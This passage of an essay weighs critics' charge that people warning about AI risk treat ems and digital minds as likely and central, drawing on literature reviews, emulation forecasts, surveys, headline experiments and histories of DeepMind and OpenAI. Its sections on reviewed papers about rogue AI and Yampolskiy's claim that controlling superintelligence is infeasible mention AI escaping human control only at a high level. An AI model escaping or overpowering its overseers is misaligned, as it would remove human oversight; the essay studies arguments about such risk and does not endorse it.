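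This answers the accusation that these writers believed somebody else's hype, but not the accusation that they added to it. A person who invents a frightening future may do more to spread the idea than one who borrows it. In that case Gleiberman's "inoculation" fits the charge better than Vinsel's term, because she had in mind people who both promote a technology and warn about it. She would still need to show that Bostrom's warnings about competition made people more willing to develop ems.

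Vinsel has since made a complaint that applies no matter who invented a scenario. He wrote in 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology but often choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which are not yet in wide use and are not hurting anyone. This applies to a philosopher of em happiness whether or not he believes the promoters. Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, treat hype as a central force in how people imagine technological futures and act on them. If they are right, a critic can add to the hype about ems just by making them vivid, even if everything the critic says is true.

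Caplan's critique of Hanson helps separate the two halves of Vinsel's idea. The critique depended on Hanson's em scenario, but Caplan disputed much of that scenario and told readers not to expect it. A reader who believed him would have come away expecting ems less.

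## Do those who warn treat digital posthumanity as likely and central?

The critics' charge covers a whole field, and Bostrom and Alexander are only two of the many people who have warned about AI. The best test would be to take a large sample of the field's writing and record what each author expects. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) came fairly close in *AI going rogue?*, although they studied AI that escapes human control rather than digital posthumanity.

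### What 81 papers leave out

On 27 September 2024, the three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic work, for articles that mention AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mention rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search produced 233 results, including 45 duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110 articles, then read those in full and dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria.

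That left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and coded how it defines AI and connects it with existential risk, how it treats time and probability, and which material, economic, institutional and social conditions it discusses on the path to an AI that nobody controls.

Bareis and colleagues found that most of the papers treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Almost none discussed the conditions for that growth, such as who would supply the chips, the money or the political support. Among the exceptions, Thorstad argued that chipmakers would run into physical limits as they made transistors smaller, and Leggett compared runaway AI to a corporate economy that already manipulates people for profit.

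The finding supports the critics' claim about likelihood, and it covers far more authors than Bostrom and Alexander. Bareis and colleagues cite Nordmann's complaint about the disappearing "if", and a paper that never discusses what out-of-control AI would require has skipped the "if" in much the way he described. Many of the papers also give numbers or dates for the danger. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for example, argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest.

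But an author can leave out the chips without thinking the outcome likely. An engineer designing sprinklers assumes a fire without first explaining how it might start. The review also reports its results in phrases such as "almost no contribution" and "a considerable proportion", without counts, so readers cannot tell how rare the exceptions were.

The review is even weaker evidence about ems, which were not its subject. A few of the papers come close to the idea of digital posthumanity. Lavazza and Vilaça, for example, suggest thinking about "heirs", humanoid robots that would carry on what is best in us if our species died out. Other papers define dangerous AI partly by consciousness or sentience. But an AI could take over the world without being conscious, and someone who fears this may have no view about who should live in it afterwards.

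The sample also leaves out books and blogs, where Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander published most of their writing about ems. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that such writing dominates the wider debate, and that critics of the field also seem to publish outside the two indexes. They conclude that the futures in their sample are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should put first. This conclusion goes further than their evidence supports, because they showed that many authors argued badly for a forecast that can still come true. AI has also advanced a great deal since September 2024.

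### Emulation is still far away

Researchers who work on brain emulation do ask what it would require. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Nobody has yet recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in a whole brain, even in a worm. Mapping the connections between neurons has progressed further, and its cost per neuron has dropped from about 16,500 dollars for the first worm to roughly 100 dollars for recent work on zebrafish larvae.

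*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a human emulation, a 2024 simulation from Fudan University in China. It included all 86 billion neurons and ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. But the researchers had to guess how the neurons were connected from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

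Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, thinks a first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls this estimate optimistic and says it could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also put emulation "a few decades away". This is hardly an independent estimate, since one of the institute's scientists co-authored the 2025 report. According to the article, scientists now see emulation as a matter of "when, not if". The reasons given there for pursuing it are mostly medical, such as understanding Alzheimer's disease and testing drugs.

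Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Such an emulation would not have any one lawyer's training or memories, so it would not be an em in Hanson's sense.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect a longer wait. In response to its still-open question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), 173 people gave a combined estimate of November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. Forty-one users also estimated the cost of running the first emulation for one hour of its own experience, and their combined estimate was 7,620 dollars.

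There would be no em economy at that price, because nobody would pay 7,620 dollars for an hour of work that a human will do for 20. The barrier might not last, since computing gets cheaper, but at present it is high. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum memo whose author worked with an AI model, estimates that one em running at normal speed would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips. On the memo's figures, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million such chips at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 ems.

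Capable AI has arrived without brain emulation, though Hanson expected emulation to come first. Today's language models do not copy the brain's structure, and Schons compares them to aeroplanes, much as Alexander did when arguing against Hanson. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016), 434 forecasters put the chance that emulation comes first at 1 percent. The question is meant to track the odds of "Ems" against other kinds of AI, and it resolves yes only if the emulated human is sane and lasting.

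Ems could still arrive after human-level AI. The memo argues that even with help from superintelligent AI, researchers would probably need a year or more to build one, because they would have to preserve, slice and photograph brain tissue and test their methods on mice. A year is a short delay, but an em that arrived after human-level AI would have to compete for work with software that did not need 20,000 chips to imitate a brain. Ems may therefore be much more likely to exist than to dominate an economy. The competitive em world that Alexander and Bostrom condemned is now unlikely by most informed estimates, and anyone who warns about AI today can ignore it.

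### Software minds by another route

The inhabitants of a digital posthumanity could be artificial successors rather than ems. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people about digital minds, conducted in February and March 2025. Respondents included researchers on digital minds, AI researchers and policy experts, philosophers, other academics and a few professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system that has subjective experience and can fare well or badly at least roughly as much as a typical human.

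The median respondent put the chance that somebody will have created a digital mind at 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be conscious in principle, at 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine learning. But they gave machine learning a 50 percent chance of producing the first digital mind and brain simulation only 15 percent, mainly because companies are already building machine learning systems.

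Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5 percent among specialists in digital minds, 35 percent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so their lower estimate does little to correct for that bias. A larger survey of AI researchers, which Caviola and Saad cite, also found even odds by 2050.

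A single conscious chatbot would count as a digital mind but would not amount to digital posthumanity, so the survey's questions about growth are more relevant. Respondents had to assume that machine learning produces the first digital mind by 2040, and then estimate how soon all digital minds together would have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. Their median answers were five years for a billion humans and ten years for a trillion. By these estimates, digital minds would have far more capacity for welfare than the 8 billion people alive now within a decade of the first one. Several respondents called these answers especially speculative, and the answers depend on an assumption that many respondents may have doubted.

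Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", meaning beings whose welfare we should care about. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 4.29 among safety researchers, 3.29 among academics and 3.21 in industry. Safety researchers' higher agreement is what the critics would predict, although the statement was only that some AIs "may" be moral patients. The sample also included only about ten people who worked on safety, most of whom had come through a single fellowship programme.

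The critics are therefore probably right that many people in and around AI safety think software minds are a serious possibility. But the people surveyed did not take that future for granted. Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds are possible, then whether and when anyone will create them, and published reasons for doubt alongside the estimates. Some respondents thought that consciousness might need a biological brain, that a catastrophe might come first, or that people might decide not to build such minds. A forecast of 50 percent by 2050 may be much too high, but critics can dispute it because it is explicit.

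### Deleting the digital people

A future can be likely without being what matters most. Caviola and Saad report that researchers working on AI safety and governance rarely mention digital minds, which would be odd if they cared about digital minds above all. But people do not always mention what they care about, so it helps to look at what their arguments depend on.

The removal test already tried on Yudkowsky and Soares's website can show this, provided it removes only digital people from the warning. A warning can involve software in two ways: a superintelligent program may be what kills everyone, or digital people may be among those whose lives would be lost. If the test also removed the program, every warning about AI would fail, whether or not digital people were central to it.

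Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) should be the hardest case for defenders. He argues that an advanced civilization could fill the reachable universe with happy people, so every year of delay means losing an enormous number of lives. To estimate how many, he takes a cluster of galaxies with about 10^13 stars. If a computer built around each star could do 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a person takes 10^17, each star could support 10^25 digital people, and the whole cluster 10^38.

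Bostrom repeats the calculation for people with ordinary bodies. He supposes that each star could support 10 billion of them, which gives 10^23 people in all. This is a million billion times smaller than the digital figure, but each second of delay would still lose about a hundred trillion potential lives.

The paper's conclusion that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed does not depend on how many people would live in the future. Suppose the settled universe would last a billion years. Cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is then worth 1 percent of a billion years, or 10 million years of happy civilization. A delay of 10 million years would lose the same amount. This is true whether 10^38 or 10^23 people are living in each of those years, because the population is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Bostrom says that a reduction in risk of one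 percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

The paper that seems to depend most on digital people therefore does not need them for its argument, which requires only a very long future that counts morally. A reader who thinks uploads are impossible, or would not be conscious, still has to answer that argument.

The critics can fairly reply that digital people make up nearly all of the total. Anyone who accepts both of Bostrom's estimates and counts every life equally must think that biological humans would be a tiny part of what humanity could lose. In this sense the critics are right that digital people are central to his picture of the future, although his advice does not depend on them.

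### Eight billion people

Other warnings do not depend on future people of any kind. About 8 billion people are alive today. If a policy cut by one percentage point the risk that all of them die in a catastrophe, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. The policy would probably make no difference, but it would have a 1 in 100 chance of saving everyone.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for things like road safety, supports spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Suppose, for example, that a government will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death. In a country of 340 million people, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 340,000 lives in expectation, counting only people already born, so the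 government should be willing to pay up to $3.4 trillion for it.

They have a political reason for leaving longtermism out. An argument from the far future implies that governments should cut the risk even if people alive now have to make extreme sacrifices, and a democratic government could not adopt such a policy.

Arguments based on living people and arguments based on future people can support different conclusions when the reduction in risk is tiny. A policy that lowered the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 living people in expectation. If it cost 80 billion dollars, that would be 10 million dollars a life, which is just about worth it. At 8 trillion dollars, it would cost far too much if only living people counted, but somebody who counts Bostrom's 10^23 or 10^38 future people would still want to pay. A critic who suspects that an argument depends on future people can therefore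 check whether it involves very small probabilities and very large sacrifices.

Leaving all future people out of the calculation also changes how long it makes sense to wait for superintelligence. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end death. About 60 million people die every year, so a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives, which would justify a delay of about sixteen months, where Bostrom's reasoning allowed 10 million years. This rough estimate ignores people's ages and assumes the best about the technology, but it shows that the case for a very long delay in return for a small gain in safety depends on counting future people, whether digital or not.

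Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the far future for their main conclusion, because they think the danger is close to certain. If halting the race to build ASI cut the risk of extinction by 90 percentage points, it would save 7.2 billion living people in expectation. By the same crude calculation, that would justify waiting 120 years. People may well reject their estimate of the danger, but their 2025 book argues against building ASI now on the grounds that everyone on Earth would die, and a reader with no interest in posthumans can accept that argument.

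Their hope that humanity will build ASI one day, by contrast, depends partly on digital people. Without them, that hope would no longer include Yudkowsky's "beings of light", but it would still include whatever an aligned ASI could do for people with bodies, such as curing their diseases.

Two public appeals from 2023 also pass the test. In one, the Center for AI Safety asked world leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the other, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Its letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", in a passage that Bareis and colleagues quote. The letter presents these software minds as a threat to the people who already exist.

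Podcast interviews provide similar evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what would cause it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because its makers would have to keep the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative messages as spam filters do. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, and neither man's argument depends on digital people existing.

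Field's survey allows a rough check on a larger group. In it, 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 57 percent agreed that some AIs may be moral patients. So at least 20 percent of the sample thought catastrophic risks deserved researchers' concern without accepting that an AI's welfare might matter. Most of them were probably not safety researchers, and Field heard back from only about a tenth of the people he wrote to. Still, concern about catastrophe does not seem to require belief in digital people.

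### Which arguments depend on them

The test gives quite different results for different arguments, sometimes by the same writer.

| Argument | What is left without digital people |
|---|---|
| Hanson: an em civilization would be better than a future without AI | Very little |
| Bostrom: em workers might be miserable | Nothing |
| Alexander: employers would take control of ems' minds | Nothing, though his economy of mindless firms remains |
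| Bostrom: safety matters more than speed | All of it, if humanity's future could be very long |
| Shulman and Thornley: governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes | All of it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: nobody should build ASI now | All of it |
| Yudkowsky: humanity should build ASI eventually | The benefits to biological people |

A writer whose argument passes the test may still care a great deal about digital people, because the test covers only the argument, not what its author hopes for. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests left more than 40 percent of their value judgments unstated, usually because those judgments seemed too obvious to mention. Shulman bases his case for government spending on people alive now, but he has also written with Bostrom about the danger of mistreating digital minds.

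The warnings about ems, which defenders cite against the critics, are better evidence that Alexander and Bostrom did not want Hanson's world than that digital minds did not matter to them. A person horrified that an em is drugged or miserable must believe that ems can suffer and that their suffering matters. Caplan, who doubted that ems would be conscious, found the same future very bright. Alexander and Bostrom could be horrified because they took digital minds seriously as possible people. This does not mean they cared about ems above all else, just as objecting to factory farming does not require thinking that chickens are what matters most about the future.

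## Do warnings crowd out other concerns or hasten the future?

A worry can take time and money from other problems even if nobody ranks it first. Critics say that warnings about AI do this and also speed up its development. Both are claims about what warnings cause, so Alexander's horror at Hanson's ems doesn't show whether either is true.

### Wishful worries

The historian of technology David Brock wrote in a 2019 Los Angeles Review of Books essay about "wishful worries", his name for problems that people would be glad to have. In *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement*, published in Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan quotes some of Brock's examples, such as how people will fight boredom once they live dramatically longer, or protect their privacy from telepathy. Brock suspects that many of us would rather think about the ethics of sex robots than about "actual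 agonies" like collapsing ecosystems and the rise of fascistic movements.

Horgan adds the fear that people who upload their minds will lose their individuality. He thinks such worries give the public a distorted picture of what science can do, and cites Prozac as one example. In 1993 the psychiatrist Peter Kramer wrote that the antidepressant could make people "better than well", and feared that anyone who was always happy might not be fully human. Horgan guesses that many readers ignored the philosophy and wanted the drug. Prozac became a blockbuster, although according to Horgan it worked no better than older antidepressants.

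Brock's phrase fits Kramer's worry better than Alexander's. Many people would like the problem of being too happy, but nobody would like an employer to control their pleasure, and extinction is worse. However, Brock's point about attention also applies to unpleasant futures, because a philosopher who spends a year on the miseries of ems can't spend that year on ecosystems.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies Brock's phrase to warnings of extinction. Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the hype around AGI "deep" because its promises concern a future with no fixed date, so nobody can check them now. In September 2024, for example, Altman spoke of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and a month later Amodei wrote that very powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. Belsunces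 Gonçalves argues that fear helps sustain such promises. It makes the technology look powerful and lets its builders pose as humanity's guardians, while biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs get less attention.

The evidence that warnings draw attention away from biased algorithms is a collection of statements by AI leaders, which shows how they want others to see AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves did not measure how much attention biased algorithms got before and after the warnings, so the loss of attention is a hypothesis. The paper also assumes that AGI is technically infeasible, which AI's progress since then has made hard to defend.

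In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for Noema magazine, the digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan gives more detail about who loses. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices plan their routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire people who fall behind. He also describes hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He thinks talk of superintelligence makes these workers' problems seem hardly worth solving, and he imagines people asking why they should reorganize the workplace if work may soon be obsolete.

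O'Sullivan argues that hearing about superintelligence makes people care less about present harms, such as those in warehouses, and not just that it leaves less time for them. Researchers can test this by telling people about superintelligence and then asking how much they care about present harms.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the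 New York Times to keep the tone consistent.

Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have dropped.

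| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
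| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually take a P value below 0.05 as a sign that luck alone is unlikely to explain a result. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to pass by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

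Only one of the six results for immediate harms is negative. That result, a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the first study, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the critics expect. The drop did not recur in the third study, where the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way and so allow for a drop of at most about 0.2. But the third study had no British participants, so it cannot rule out a stronger reaction in Britain.

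One LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from the experiments that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Her wording is closer to what she and Gilardi found, because their participants read five headlines once, whereas people who follow the news have read about AI doom for years.

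The experiments also let participants rate one concern highly without lowering their rating of another. They could give extinction and biased hiring software 9 out of 10 each. But a foundation with 10 million dollars cannot give 9 million to each, and a parliamentary committee has limited days to hear witnesses. The first two studies also had participants rank AI's effects, which does force a choice, but the results in the table all come from separate ratings.

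*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, reaches a similar judgement. It counts the experiments as evidence that warnings do not distract individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

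Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention long enough to crowd out many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for foundations and campaign groups, found that such warnings had not produced lasting mobilization. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death, and report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings could still crowd out other concerns in budgets, though, because a few officials and donors can change a budget without public support.

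### Budgets, laws and research

A field can receive a smaller share of the money without receiving less money. Suppose funders spend 10 million dollars a year studying biased algorithms and nothing on extinction. Then new donors, frightened by what they have read, give 20 million to prevent extinction. The study of bias now gets a third of the total instead of all of it, but it still gets 10 million. If those donors would otherwise have spent the 20 million on work on bias, the critics would be right about crowding out, even though the shares would be the same.

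O'Sullivan's evidence shows that believers in extinction risk gained influence. Philanthropists who identify with effective altruism paid for research on AI safety and for organizations that advise governments, and Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce included people with documented links to the movement. He also says that young researchers see where the money is and choose to study superintelligence over present harms. But he gives no figures for what research on present harms lost, or for how many of those young researchers would otherwise have studied such harms.

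The laws O'Sullivan discusses give mixed support to his view that lawmakers concentrate on the future. President Biden's 2023 executive order supports it. The order mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but O'Sullivan points out that its strongest requirements fell on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. The European Union's AI Act regulates present harms and also has a section on risks from the most powerful models, which shows that lawmakers can deal with both. We can't tell from either law what the same lawmakers would have done about warehouses if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

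*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the critics' argument. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from real harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry. Even if the worry did bring in money, people would not necessarily neglect present harms as a result, and the paper notes that companies care a good deal about harms that could damage their brands.

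The paper allows that technology executives who resist regulation while proposing to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms. This charge is more plausible than the general one, because an executive who talks about extinction has products on the market and something to gain if regulators look elsewhere, while a psychiatrist with a blog has neither. Ems are also a tiny subject, so writing about em wages is unlikely to have taken much attention from Amazon's warehouses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that probably no more than 5,000 people in the world work on anything close to brain emulation, even counting everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

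### Prophecies that change what happens

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his main example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails that day because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once.

Merton had already discussed the opposite case in 1936. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became concentrated. His followers' warnings helped workers organize, and their unions slowed the trend he had predicted. Such a prophecy defeats itself, which makes its success hard to recognize afterwards. If people heed a warning and no disaster follows, sceptics can say there was never any danger.

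In his 1993 dissertation, *Promising Technology*, the innovation scholar Harro van Lente studied how expectations steer technology. Engineers who want support promise that a technology will do something. Once funders accept the promise, the engineers have to keep it and their rivals feel they must match it, so the promise becomes a requirement. Moore's law, for example, began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing, and chipmakers later used it as a schedule.

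Van Lente and colleagues later found, in work that Belsunces Gonçalves draws on, that technologies with vague uses support a wider range of expectations than narrow ones and can recover more easily from disappointment. AGI is about as vague as a technology can be. An em is much narrower, because it either thinks and acts as its original would or it doesn't.

O'Sullivan thinks the prophecy of superintelligence fulfils itself by attracting resources. Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies with the money, and other kinds of AI go unfunded. The future then matches the prediction "not because the prediction was accurate, but because it commanded resources." This is van Lente's process, and it is plausible up to a point. But O'Sullivan also points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the middle of the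 last century. Those promises attracted money too, yet human-level AI did not arrive on time. Expectations can speed up a technology only when engineers know how to build it.

A warning about AI can be both self-fulfilling and self-defeating, in Merton's sense. Suppose someone warns that superintelligence is possible, would be enormously powerful and would probably kill everyone. An ambitious reader may act on the first two claims and set up a company to build it, while a legislator may act on the third and try to stop it.

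### Did the people who warned start the race?

In the 2024 Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres argued that nobody had done more to accelerate the race to AGI than the people who feared it. Much of the evidence concerns Yudkowsky, who in 2001 created a mailing list whose subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself. In 2006 he founded a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion and asked for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million.

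Torres's other main example is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who calls AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century. Tallinn invested in DeepMind in 2011 and co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, and in 2023 he was one of the first to sign the Institute's letter calling for a pause.

Altman also wrote in his message that Yudkowsky had "helped DeepMind get funding" at a time when few respectable people took AGI seriously, and joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Torres, who lightly edited the message for readability, concedes that Altman was partly trolling but thinks he was right. The New York Times also reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky and his writings had played key roles in the creation of both OpenAI and DeepMind.

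This is good evidence that people in the safety movement helped to start the race, but weaker evidence that their warnings did. A conference that brings an entrepreneur and an investor together can speed up AI even if no speaker mentions extinction. Yudkowsky was also an accelerationist for several years, and the mailing list's stated aims seem accelerationist.

Tallinn's case is a better example of a warning having this effect. Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced him that AGI could threaten humanity's survival, and he later helped fund a company trying to build it. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI the same year. Torres attributes such choices to the belief that somebody will build AGI eventually, so it should be people who take the danger seriously.

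Anyone who reasons this way has to believe both that AGI is dangerous and that it is coming regardless. A warning that doesn't challenge AGI's arrival therefore gives a worried investor a reason to fund a careful company. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that people can and must prevent ASI, which gives that investor no such reason. The AGI case is the best evidence that assuming a technology will arrive can have practical effects, and the people who made that assumption about AGI had the money to act on it.

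Torres goes further and suggests that without the "doomers" there would probably be no race at all, which is hard to establish. Hassabis might have found 1.85 million dollars elsewhere, so the evidence gives much better support to Torres's more cautious claim that DeepMind might not have got off the ground without the Summit, "or at least not when it did". The rival explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry, covers only the boom after 2022, when DeepMind and OpenAI were already years old. ChatGPT was OpenAI's product, so if fear helped to create OpenAI, it also had a part in that boom.

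### Attempts to stop

The warnings have also led people to try to slow AI down, with little success so far. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and four months later announced a new AI company, xAI. Biden's executive order required some developers to show that their models stayed within safety limits, but American policy shifted towards faster development in 2025.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason magazine described it that November in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority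 for the next Congress.

A bill like this shows that the demand to stop superintelligence has reached legislators, though it has not yet stopped anything. Meanwhile, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent billions of dollars. On the present record, people who feared AGI have done more to start the race than to slow it, though much of that effect came from their money and conferences. A single effective law could change that, because a few companies lead the race and a government could restrict all those under its jurisdiction at once.

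### The case for ems as a safety measure

The critics' case is easier to state for ems, or uploaded minds, because Bostrom both warned about them and helped to plan the technology. His 2008 report with Sandberg described the scanners, software and computers that engineers would need. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the two men put the chance of success by 2064 at about 50 percent.

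Little seems to have come of it for a long time. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) says its organizers knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the technology since that report. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson's book and Alexander's attack on it appeared during those fifteen years. If horror at em worlds had drawn many researchers to emulation, somebody would probably have updated the plan.

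Fear of AI revived interest in emulation. Nobody knows how to write human values into an AI, but proponents argue that an em would already have them because engineers would copy it from a human brain. A few trustworthy ems might then help to control AIs or solve alignment. Some people who came to expect AGI sooner therefore asked whether researchers could speed up emulation so that it arrived first. They call this "differential technology development", changing the order in which technologies appear so that safer ones are ready before dangerous ones.

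The idea predates 2023. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) describes an earlier workshop by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation. The foundation's chairman, Randal Koene, interviewed the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, Sandberg, and Tallinn, who had funded both DeepMind and the campaign against extinction.

In 2023 the Foresight Institute, which supports research on ambitious technologies, held a two-day workshop where it asked researchers, entrepreneurs and funders whether emulation could move faster and whether any risks or ethical problems were reasons against it. Sandberg called his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, Or too Little, Too Late?", so even a long-standing supporter doubted that ems would arrive in time. *EA relevant Foresight Institute workshops in 2023* shows that effective altruists were part of the intended audience. A second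 workshop followed in Berkeley in May 2024. *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* gives the same reasoning and widens the subject to devices that connect brains to computers.

People who worry about AI also oppose this plan. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that researchers cannot reach a whole emulation without first making partial ones, and that AI companies could use these to build more capable systems long before anyone had a trustworthy whole emulation. The post compares this with AI safety research, which it says has meaningfully accelerated AI without working out how to align it. A description of the 2023 workshop on the Lifeboat Foundation's website says people had raised similar concerns before without reaching a consensus.

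All of this amounts to very little support. The Foresight Institute says that 60 experts attended the two-day workshop in 2024, which comes to 120 person-days of work. The field is small, but its researchers do hundreds of times as much work in a year. Schons's optimistic estimate was that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI alone raised up to $40 billion in one funding round in April 2025.

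The 2023 workshop may have influenced later work on emulation. Niccolò Zanichelli spoke there about what AI could do for emulation, and he was first author on the 2025 report on the state of the field, which aims to attract new talent. This is only weak evidence of a link between worry about AI and work on emulation, because the report leaves ethical and social questions aside and Zanichelli may well have written it without the workshop. The Foresight Institute also promotes nanotechnology and space exploration, so it might have taken up emulation even if nobody there had feared AGI.

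Warnings about em worlds have no comparable link to efforts to build ems. None of these workshops offered the misery of em workers as a reason to build them. The people who wanted to speed up emulation were afraid of ASI and hoped a copied human would be safer than an invented mind. Alexander's review gives them a reason to doubt that hope, because an em whose employer edits its desires may not keep the values of the person it was copied from.

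## Do the critics and the public share the same horizon?

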